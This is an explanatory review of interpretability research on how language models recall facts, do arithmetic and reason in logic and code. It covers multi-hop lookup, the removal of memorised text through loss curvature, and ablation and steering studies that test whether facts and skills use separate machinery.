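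Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the model runs the same layers twice. This looped model learned to answer every type of question, including those with an unpractised second fact. An ordinary transformer can carry out steps in order, but it may need a separate copy of the same lookup for each step, whereas column addition uses one table of digit sums for every column.

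Large pretrained models show a similar weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was a natural fact. This may be because natural facts appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including some that required them as a second step, but the study doesn't establish that explanation.

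Longer chains of facts also look less orderly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J and Llama3-8B on questions that require two, three or four facts. When Llama3-8B could recall every fact separately, it correctly answered 59% of two-fact questions and 41% of those with three or four. The researchers also copied vectors from inside the model into a neutral prompt to see which names the model could decode from them. With two facts, they found no reversal of the expected order, in which intermediate names become decodable before the final answer. With four, the final answer became decodable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate name became decodable at the subject's position at layer 5.6.

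Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many related facts at once and later select among them, much as votes accumulate in the recall of a single fact. Their measurements are evidence against a strict sequence in which the model recalls one fact per stage. The measurements don't show that the early trace of the answer determines the output, and the researchers acknowledge that readings from early layers are noisy. The clean chain from Dallas to Austin may be typical only of short questions.

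### Logic and code in a single pass

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". The symbol ¬ means "not", so the answer is "True". The models had to answer immediately. The researchers replaced activity with its average at different layers and found that the stated facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the final question in late layers. In the middle layers, some attention heads also retrieved the variables' truth values from earlier in the problem.

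The stages kept the same order when the facts came after the expression in the prompt, so they don't just follow the order of the text. However, the analysis included only problems that a model answered correctly both before and after the researchers changed a fact. Llama-3.1-8B did so on 38% of problems. The result therefore shows only how correct answers arise, and each stage could still contain heuristics.

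Code provides a stricter test, because two programs can specify the same calculation. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote short Python programs in two versions, one with a loop and one with the repeated steps written out. A model that extracted the calculation and ran it should do equally well on both, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better with loops. A probe could find the correct answer inside the model at a similar depth in both versions, but with the written-out steps the model more often failed to turn that answer into a form its later layers could use.

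For programs in which two variables changed together, the researchers traced much of the gap to late MLP layers. Copying the output of two of these layers from the loop version into the other version closed 83% of the difference in the correct answer's logit, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. The model formed a usable answer and kept it to the end in 61% of programs with function calls one level deep, but in only 2.5% of programs with calls three levels deep.

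Closing brackets is a simpler task, and its mechanism looks much more like the one for arithmetic. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with up to 7 billion parameters as they completed code that needed between one and four closing brackets. Many attention heads and neurons influenced the answer, and most of them promoted wrong answers along with the right one. But one head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model. Amplifying the most reliable components raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to about 100%, and the same technique improved Pythia-6.9B's arithmetic by up to 20%.

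Rai and colleagues conclude that these models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. Nikankin and colleagues left out this possibility when they explained arithmetic errors by weak support for the right answer. However, the result does not show that the reliable head runs a bracket-counting algorithm. Within each type of problem, the prompts differed only in a three-digit number, so the head only had to distinguish four templates.

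### One pass and many written steps

All these experiments concern what a model can do before it writes the next token. A model that writes out its reasoning runs through its layers again for every token and can read what it has already written. It can therefore run an algorithm across tokens, even if heuristics produce every token. In column addition, for example, it can write down each digit and carry, then read the carry when it reaches the next column. No single pass needs more than a digit sum and a carry, because the model can use the text to keep track of intermediate results and the next step.

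Writing out the intermediate answer also avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified. Once the model has written "Texas", the word enters at the first layer like any other input, and the layers that store the state's capital can use it.

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied this division of labour in four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The task was to derive conclusions from a list of facts and rules, and worked examples in the prompt showed how to search, for instance by following up the earliest facts first. The models predicted most tokens with high confidence, and these tokens were mostly formatting. Confidence was low mainly where the models had to choose a fact, decide whether to add another, or choose a rule.

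About 3% of the attention heads retrieved the information for these choices, while higher layers combined it and followed the search strategy. Disabling the important heads greatly reduced performance on two deduction benchmarks, but only slightly on a test of general knowledge. The researchers examined only attention heads because they assumed that MLP layers mainly store facts, so they would have missed any heuristics in the MLP neurons. The procedure was also unreliable, with Qwen3-8B getting about 65% of individual steps right. If errors were independent, it would complete a five-step derivation without a mistake only about 12% of the time.

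Models can carry information from one step to the next without writing it down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" can become active at the line break before the second line, and changing them there changes how that line ends. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports something similar for small models trained on synthetic school mathematics. Probes could detect some mistakes before the model wrote its first step, because the model had already wrongly marked a quantity as needed or ready to calculate.

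### Tracing memorisation token by token

If heuristics produce the individual steps, familiar phrases from the training data should sometimes cause errors in written reasoning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for such errors in OLMo 2 13B, whose training text is public and searchable. For each token examined, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and counted how often each one followed the immediately preceding words in the training text. The local memorisation score is the rank correlation between these counts and the model's probabilities. It approaches 1 when the model ranks the candidates by how common they are in that context. Two further scores use influential words that appear together with the candidates in the training text. One takes these words from the question, and the other from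 earlier in the answer.

In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list. It wrote "appearing 5 times", but the right number was 6. The local score for the "5" was 0.81, which suggests that the model chose a common continuation instead of using its count.

The researchers tested four tasks in a common version and in rarer versions, for example with longer numbers, decimals or binary. For each task and version, they sampled 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions. A separate model trained to grade reasoning found the first faulty step in each incorrect solution, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in that step. The last two columns of the table show the share of wrong tokens whose local score was the highest of the three.

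| Task | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare | Local score highest, common | Local score highest, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 82.0% | 25.6% | 67% | 47% |
| Calculating a formula | 89.8% | 39.3% | 52% | 44% |
| Counting items | 43.1% | 19.2% | 52% | 66% |
| Capitalising titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 65% | 65% |

The paper's summary attributes up to 67% of wrong tokens to local memorisation. This doesn't mean that memorisation caused two-thirds of the errors, because the comparison is only between three kinds of memorisation, and one of them will nearly always score highest even if none had much influence. A better test is whether the scores can locate mistakes. In a faulty step, the token with the highest score was one of the wrong ones 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random choice. The scores do help locate mistakes, then, but a correlation with word frequencies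 can't show what the model computed. The fall in accuracy is ambiguous too, because binary and longer numbers also make the calculations harder.

Memorisation often helped. Correct steps had higher scores than faulty ones on the common versions, but faulty steps scored higher on the rare versions. Familiar continuations are useful when the problem resembles the training text, as we would expect of heuristics. Writing out the steps could also interfere with recall. On familiar book titles, the model was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 26.7% when it reasoned first.

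### The models nobody has dissected

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Most of the open ones have at most 14 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. The strongest current models prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, but no published circuit analysis shows how these models do arithmetic or find proofs.

We can't tell from larger models' success which mechanism they use within a forward pass. A larger model has more layers to chain lookups, more room to store the same fact at several depths, and more neurons for narrow rules. Better performance could come from a cleaner procedure, a more complete bag of heuristics, or both.

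Long proofs are more informative about what happens across written steps. A model that got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected its mistakes would complete a thousand steps without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. A model that regularly produces correct arguments of that length must either make far fewer errors or find and repair them. Checking and repairing steps can be a reliable procedure even when the steps come from heuristics that sometimes fail.

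## What happens to facts, sums and logic when memorised text is cut from the weights?

Most of the experiments so far looked at one kind of task, which makes it hard to compare recalling a capital with adding two numbers. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire compared many abilities by removing the parts of a model's weights that mattered most for reciting memorised text and measuring what else the model lost. Factual recall suffered, arithmetic suffered somewhat more, and logic puzzles without numbers hardly suffered at all, an order that a simple division between facts and skills doesn't predict.

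### Why memorised text looks flat

Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. A small step of length ε in a direction with curvature *c* raises the loss by about ½*c*ε².

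Earlier studies associated memorisation with high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy proposed the curvature around a training image as a measure of how far a network has memorised it. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that curvature over the training images also rises as image generators memorise them. The usual explanation is that reciting a passage requires some weights to have almost exactly the right values, so a small change disrupts the recitation. Merullo and colleagues instead found memorised text in the flattest directions, because they averaged the curvature over many examples.

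Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for a single memorised passage and 0 for 99 other examples, so its average curvature is 0.5. A second direction, which every example depends on, has a curvature of 2 for all of them, so its average is 2. A step of 0.1 in the first direction raises the loss on the memorised passage by 0.25 but the average loss by only 0.0025. The same step in the second direction raises the loss on every example, and therefore the average, by 0.01. The first step therefore raises the loss on the memorised passage 25 times as much as the second does, but raises the average loss only a quarter as much.

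A low average therefore identifies weights that matter to few examples. These include weights that store one passage, but could also include weights that carry out a genuine calculation the training text rarely requires.

### Removing the flat directions

The main experiments used OLMo 2 7B, a 32-layer model. Measuring curvature exactly is impractical at this size, because a single matrix with 45 million weights has about two quadrillion pairs of weights. The researchers instead approximated it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables for each matrix.

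To fill in these tables, they ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each matrix in the MLP layers, they recorded the vector *a* that went in and the gradient *g*, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in what came out. The approximation is

*F* ≈ *G* ⊗ *A*, with *A* = average of *aa*ᵀ and *G* = average of *gg*ᵀ

where *F* describes the curvature for every combination of weights, and the symbol ⊗ means that each entry of one table multiplies the whole of the other. The eigenvectors of *A* are perpendicular input directions, and each has an eigenvalue μ that shows how strong the input typically is along it. The eigenvectors of *G* are output directions, with eigenvalues λ that show how sensitive the loss is to them. Pairing an output direction with an input direction gives one component of the weight matrix, which reads from the input direction and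 writes to the output direction. Its estimated curvature is λμ.

The researchers ranked the components by this product, kept the highest until they accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. This can remove most of a matrix. For example, if the output eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the input eigenvalues are 3 and 0.5, the four products are 12, 3, 2 and 0.5. The first makes up 69% of the total, so the other three components are set to zero.

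K-FAC treats the strength of the input and the sensitivity of the output as unrelated, which pushes rarely used components further down the ranking. For example, if a component has an input strength of 1 and a sensitivity of 50 on one example in 100, and zero for both on the others, its true average curvature is 0.5. K-FAC multiplies the two averages, 0.01 and 0.5, and gets 0.005.

Merullo and colleagues made the cut in layers 23 to 25, in the two matrices that determine how strongly each neuron fires, and left the value vectors unchanged. In the key-value picture, this made the patterns that neurons respond to cruder without changing what the neurons write.

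The researchers tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens from its training text and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. On passages chosen because the model had memorised them, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to choose the settings, it fell to 16.1%. Some memorised text remained, though. When the researchers moved the start of the prompt, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

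The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, so the probability it gave to the actual next token fell by about a sixth on average. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same average error.

An experiment with image classifiers tested the method more cleanly, because the researchers knew exactly what the networks had to memorise. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which no general rule could predict. After a similar edit, one network repeated those labels 3.5% of the time, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In this case, the flat directions held mostly memorised material.

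### How much of each ability survived

The table shows the share of the original accuracy that the edited language model kept, with one example of each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Accuracy kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic without numbers | 95–106% | Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% |
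| Facts from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Recited text | 3–16% | Passages from the training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |

The two versions of TriviaQA make the best comparison. They were about equally hard for the unedited model, but the edited model kept 95% of its accuracy when it could read the answer in the prompt and 83% when it had to recall the answer. So the edit impaired recall more than it impaired reading the question or writing an answer.

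The evidence that logic is robust is more mixed. Some tasks in the researchers' wider results could hardly have shown any damage, because the unedited model already scored close to chance. For example, it scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% on tracking three, five and seven shuffled objects, where guessing gives about 33%, 20% and 14%. Two other tasks provide better evidence. After the edit, the score on a puzzle about who is lying went from 82.4% to 82.8%, and the score on putting five objects in order stayed at 40.4%, twice the rate for guessing.

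The edited model answers 12 more of the 250 true-or-false expressions correctly than the unedited model. The researchers give the example "False or not (True) and False", which the unedited model wrongly evaluates as true. The edited model correctly answers "False", but its working is wrong. It still evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, and gets the right result only because it then joins the parts with "and" instead of "or". The slightly higher score is therefore weak evidence that removing memorised material improved the model's reasoning.

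Merullo and colleagues also compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that learns which individual weights to switch off so that a model stops reciting a chosen list of passages. BalancedSubnet was nearly as effective on similar passages, leaving 6.0% intact, but it left 60.0% of the historical quotations. It did much less harm to facts and sums, with TriviaQA falling only to 76.6% and GSM8K to 61.0%. A model can evidently stop reciting particular passages and still do most of its arithmetic. The larger losses from the researchers' own edit came from removing a whole region of the weights that recitation, recall and arithmetic all use to some extent.

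### The right method and the wrong sum

One GSM8K problem gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston, and asks for the total. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly worked out 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but then added the three numbers to get 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* presents this error as typical and attributes the losses in mathematics largely to mistakes in calculation rather than reasoning.

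The results by subject are consistent with that reading. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%. Most questions have ten options, so the edit removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing in mathematics. Business also started at 26.1% but fell to 20.4%, perhaps because many of its questions involve calculation. The three subjects had similar starting scores, so general difficulty can't explain why computer science didn't fall too.

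Accuracy also fell steeply on two tasks outside the mathematics group. It dropped from 29.2% to 11.6% on arithmetic expressions with several operations, and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects in a list.

If the edit causes an error in one calculation in ten, about 66% of previously correct four-step solutions will still be correct, which matches the result on GSM8K. But accuracy also fell substantially on the mathematics group's test of two-digit addition and subtraction, where each problem requires only one calculation.

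### Company bosses and largest cities

The averages for factual recall hide large differences between kinds of fact. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of relation, such as the largest city of a country or the chief executive of a company. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries and the lead singers of bands changed by a few points at most.

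The researchers attribute this to how often the training text mentions a subject and its answer together. They didn't count these mentions directly, but ranked the relations by a related measure from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the ranking is approximate. The explanation follows from the way they measured curvature, since weights that help to predict many passages have higher average curvature. Their sample outputs show something similar for recited text. After the edit, the model still correctly continued "We the People of the United States" and the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog.

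Some kinds of fact survived almost intact and others nearly disappeared, so survival varied much more among kinds of fact than it did between factual recall and arithmetic on average. The best predictor of whether a mechanism survives seems to be how widely the model uses it across the training text. A common fact can rank above a rare skill on that measure, even if the model retrieves the fact by pure lookup.

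### Memorised sums or delicate calculation?

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in arithmetic performance. A model with 7 billion parameters may have memorised many sums, or precise calculation may require weights that few other tasks use. They say their results don't show which explanation is correct, and that the flat directions could contain a sophisticated structure like the helix Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

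The heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B show that these explanations can overlap. One neuron can help with thousands of subtractions, but if few training passages contain any subtraction, its weights will still have low average curvature, and the edit will treat it the same way as a neuron that stores a telephone number.

Arithmetic may also be fragile because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. On GPT-J's helix, for example, an answer that is off by 10 scores nearly as high as the correct answer, so a slight change in the votes could put it ahead. The wrong total of 220 for the sheep has the correct first and last digits, which fits with most of the votes still being in place. A true-or-false puzzle has only one wrong answer, and the model may score it far below the right one. If so, equal damage to the weights would cause more errors in sums than in logic, even if both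 relied equally on memorised material.

Researchers could test the first explanation directly by counting how often each two-digit sum appears in OLMo's public training data and checking whether the model still gets the common ones right after the edit. If the model has memorised its sums one by one, a common sum such as "25 + 25" should survive far better than a rarer one such as "37 + 48". If it calculates them with shared but rarely used components, the frequency of an individual sum should matter little, and errors should depend on properties of the answer, such as its size or last digit.

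The choice of layers complicates both explanations. The researchers searched for the layers and threshold that best suppressed recitation, and published task results only for that configuration. In Llama3-8B, which also has 32 layers, the answer to a sum can be read from about halfway through the layers. If OLMo 2 works similarly, the edited layers, 23 to 25, come after much of the calculation, and the edit may mainly impair the step that turns a nearly finished result into a token. The same could be true of facts, which Llama 3.1 8B can usually retrieve from a name within its first few layers. Editing earlier layers might change how the tasks rank.

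### Would other kinds of damage have the same effect?

If arithmetic breaks under almost any damage, its fall after this edit is weak evidence about memorisation. For comparison, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed whole layers, one at a time, from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, without sorting the weights by curvature. Removing certain layers sharply lowered performance on word problems and code, while summarisation mostly held up.

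They also gave the models 200 short problems with single-digit answers, such as "(7 + 5) − 6". Llama's accuracy dropped substantially when they removed layers near the middle, so the damage affected calculation and not just the ability to write out long solutions. In one of their examples, a pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs each per day, then gave the product as 364 instead of 192.

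This cruder intervention causes the same kind of failure as in the sheep problem, so sound reasoning followed by a wrong sum is not distinctive evidence that arithmetic shares weights with recited text. A better control would remove the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers of OLMo 2 and compare the losses on every task. The published task results include BalancedSubnet but not this control.

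Before making the cut, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly different inputs activated the components at the top and bottom of the ranking. Memorised passages activated the bottom components about 1.6 times as strongly as a set of science questions did. Two-digit sums also activated the bottom components more strongly than ordinary text did. So even in the intact model, arithmetic uses the flat directions more than ordinary text does, which general fragility wouldn't explain.

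Other ways of weakening models have harmed abilities in partly the same order. In *MemoryLLM* (2026), reducing the contribution of the feed-forward layers harmed tasks that rely on recall more than tasks that rely on reasoning. *Beyond Variance* (2026) found that singular value decomposition, a standard compression method, preserved grammar but lost facts. This method keeps the largest components of a matrix regardless of how much the loss depends on them. However, *The Truth is in There* (2023) reports that removing the minor components of a single matrix can make a model more accurate, so an occasional gain after an edit may have nothing to do with curvature.

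### Does the scale hold up in later work?

The order of tasks is still based on a single model. Merullo and colleagues repeated the recitation test on OLMo 2 1B, where exact recitation fell from 98.5% to 2.8%, but their detailed task results are for the 7B version. An outside project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, aimed to reproduce the edit on the smaller model, but it gives no measurements of its own and lists the original paper's figures as expected results.

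Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the underlying idea in networks small enough to compute each layer's curvature matrix without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, the network recognised ordinary pictures almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they restored directions, so they found no separation there.

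A small transformer had to infer a rule from examples in its prompt, and it had memorised the rules it saw in training. Removing flat directions from the MLP in its second block made it better at rules it had never seen, recovering about half of the performance it had lost since its peak earlier in training. Doing the same to that block's attention part only made it worse. These results support the link between flat directions and memorisation, though none of the experiments involved language or arithmetic.

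Bernstein and colleagues also show mathematically how a useful feature can disappear along with memorised noise. In their simplified model, each noise feature has a variance of 1, and a useful feature stands out only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(*d*/*m*), where *d* is the number of noise features and *m* is the effective number of examples. With 100 noise features and 400 examples, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.2 then mixes with the noise, so removing the flat directions also removes part of the feature. Arithmetic could therefore suffer even if the model had not memorised any sums.

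A second line of work shows that editing weights along flat directions need not harm arithmetic. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) used K-FAC to find flat directions, those with low curvature on Wikipedia text, and wrote 3,000 new facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct along them. The model's GSM8K score was 73.5% before the edits and between 74.0% and 76.5% afterwards, depending on the set of facts. Fine-tuning on the same facts without the restriction to flat directions reduced the score to between 18.0% and 59.0%.

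This is compatible with the result from OLMo 2. Ikram and colleagues made limited changes along these directions, in a different model and in different matrices, whereas Merullo and colleagues deleted components outright. Deleting a component disables everything that uses it, while a small change may barely affect how the model uses it in a sum. The comparison does rule out the idea that any change along a flat direction will break arithmetic.

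Which directions count as flat also depends on the data used to measure curvature. In the noisy-label experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, the separation across the whole network was clear when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images but broke down when they included the mislabelled ones. The same should apply to sums. If a direction has a curvature of 2 on arithmetic and 0 on everything else, its average is 0.02 in a sample with 1% arithmetic and 1 in a sample that is half arithmetic. An edit based on the second sample would be much more likely to keep it. Arithmetic may therefore rank below factual recall because of the mix of text in the sample as well as the way the model calculates.

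## What is the best evidence that facts and skills use separate machinery?

Merullo and colleagues deleted flat directions from a model and found that factual recall fell while performance on logic puzzles barely dropped. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation, meaning that one kind of damage harms one task and spares another. It is weak evidence of separate machinery because the harmed task may simply be easier to disrupt. The evidence is much stronger if a different kind of damage has the reverse effect, which makes the result a double dissociation.

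### Why one kind of damage is not enough

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) shows that a single dissociation can mislead. The experiment removed whole groups of components from two models, one Qwen and one Falcon, that combine attention with a second way of carrying information along the text. Scores on the word problems of GSM8K fell to 0% under nearly every removal. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual judgement, mostly fell by less than 6%, and one removal raised Falcon's score by 4.1%. Mathematics might depend on the removed parts more than facts do, or the scores might differ because a word problem needs several correct steps in a row, so almost any damage could ruin it.

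Suppose a model has 100 units of some general resource, and sums need 70 of them while facts need 40. Damage that leaves 60 units harms sums but not facts. No amount of damage can harm facts but not sums, because a model with fewer than 40 units also has fewer than 70. If researchers then find damage that does harm facts but not sums, the two tasks must differ in more than difficulty.

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove a sharp boundary. Suppose 100 components lie on a sliding scale, where component number *i* contributes *i* parts to sums and 100 − *i* parts to facts. Removing the 20 components most specialised in sums takes away 36% of the support for sums and only 4% of the support for facts. Removing the 20 at the other end does the reverse. The results suggest two separate machines, although the components change gradually along the scale. To establish a boundary, researchers also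 have to show that few components lie in between.

### Recall against reasoning in sixty questions

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for a double dissociation between recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles in which the model had to infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. The researchers identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that responded differently to the two kinds of question, then disabled them.

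| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

The boundary view predicts this pattern, but 15% of 30 questions is only four or five answers. The two sets of questions also differ in more than the need to reason. In one reasoning question, the prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and the model has to name the continent Paris is in. The model can copy that answer from the prompt, so the experiment may partly separate recall from reading.

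It is also unclear where the two kinds of components are. Fartale and colleagues describe early layers as supporting recall and late layers as supporting reasoning, and Yang and Gao (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, report a similar order. But in the Qwen model, the layers that consistently specialised in reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that specialised in recall included 17, 19 and 25.

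### A direction that separates two kinds of question

Other researchers have looked for the boundary in a model's activity rather than in its components. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. They gave the models reasoning questions, such as how much (5 + 2) × 3 is, and recall questions, such as what the capital of the USA is. At each layer, they took the residual stream *h* at the last token and calculated

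*r* = (average *h* over reasoning questions) − (average *h* over recall questions)

The result, *r*, is a direction from typical recall activity towards typical reasoning activity. In the middle layers, position along *r* mostly separated the reasoning questions from the recall questions, in both English and Chinese and across many subjects.

The researchers then steered the four basic models by replacing *h* with *h* + α*r*. They used a positive α for reasoning tests and a negative α for recall tests, and chose the size of α using separate questions. Llama3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 49.0% to 53.1%. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 33.4% to 35.6%. Across all models and tests, the gains ranged from 0 to 15.5 points.

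Changing α also affected the two kinds of task in opposite ways. Raising it improved scores on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which has the same kinds of problem with different numbers. Lowering it clearly hurt scores on GSM-Symbolic but improved them on the recall questions. This resembles a double dissociation, and it is better evidence than the separation of the questions alone because it came from intervening in the models.

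The main doubt is that the direction could partly encode whether a text contains numbers. For one of the tests, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning), and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as reasoning. They told GPT-4o to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, so a question with numbers needed only one calculation step to count as reasoning, while a question without them needed two. GSM8K problems are also full of numbers, and PopQA questions mostly aren't. Pushing the model towards numerical text might well help it with word problems.

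Hong and colleagues also tried steering on 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered incorrectly and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's score. Accuracy rose from 0% to 21%. Since the researchers had selected only wrong answers, any change could only raise the score, and random answers would get about 10% right because the questions have up to ten options. One question asked how a sound wave's speed changes if its frequency is four times higher. The model first answered that the speed falls to a quarter, but after steering towards recall it correctly answered that the speed stays the same. GPT-4o had classed this as a recall question, but a person could reasonably class it as recall or reasoning.

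The positions along the direction look more like a continuum than two groups. In Llama3-8B, they rose steadily with GPT-4o's scores (rank correlation 0.84), and programming tasks fell near the middle. Steering also doesn't show that the two ends use different machinery. A model could represent the type of question and still use many of the same neurons to answer both types.

### What happens to the direction after more training

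Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much such a direction depends on wording and whether it persists after further training. The experiment gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of roughly equal length. At the best layer, Nabi could correctly classify all but about one of the 400 prompts by their position along a single direction.

A classifier that only counted the words in each prompt, without using the model, made about 16 errors. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use such different vocabulary that the words alone are nearly always enough to tell them apart. The direction also separated the two almost perfectly in the first layers, before the model could have done much reasoning. In those layers, a randomly chosen mathematics problem lay further towards the reasoning end than a randomly chosen factual question about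 99% of the time.

Nabi then repeated the measurements on a version of the model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. A newly calculated direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it differed from the original. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.45 across layers (an angle of about 63°) and fell to 0.17 at its lowest. The original direction may therefore not be a reliable marker of reasoning in the retrained model.

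The rotation doesn't show that the model changed how it reasons, because the whole residual stream had shifted and Nabi did not test whether the rotation was specific to this direction. Many directions can also separate the same two groups, and even in the original model, two methods of calculating the direction gave results with an average cosine similarity of 0.85.

The experiment also included no intervention, so it can't show whether the model uses the direction. A model might represent the difference between mathematics and trivia without using it to choose a method. Similarly, Pythia-2.8B represents whether an athlete is called George, which hardly helps it recall the athlete's sport.

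### Neurons for different subjects

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, provide the most convincing double dissociation, although it is between subject areas rather than between facts and skills. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

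Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron, the researchers calculated

importance = (activity on the first problem − activity on the second) × gradient

where the gradient shows how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. A neuron with activities of 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.2, for example, scores 0.4. This estimates the effect of patching each neuron without having to patch them one by one.

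The researchers then patched the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task while the model did another. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

| Domain the neurons came from | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

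Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9% in the targeted domain and by 2.5% in other domains. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain this gap, because the models' average accuracy was similar in every domain, between 81% and 85%, and targeting any domain mainly damaged that domain. The pattern also held when the researchers selected as few as 0.05% or as many as 5% of the neurons.

A more serious concern was that vocabulary might explain the four groups, since social problems mention feelings and physical problems mention materials. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's neurons divided into only two groups, language and everything else. If vocabulary alone had produced the four groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 as well.

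A sliding scale could produce a similar ratio between the two kinds of damage, as in the example with 100 components. But when the researchers used a program to group the tasks by shared neurons, without giving it the domains, its groups closely matched the original four. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their important neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This suggests that the tasks form clusters with comparatively little in between.

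The method overlooks neurons that behave identically on both problems in a pair. A neuron that responds to any request for a sum is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so its measured importance is zero, however much the model relies on it. If different domains share such general machinery, the experiment would make them look more separate than they are.

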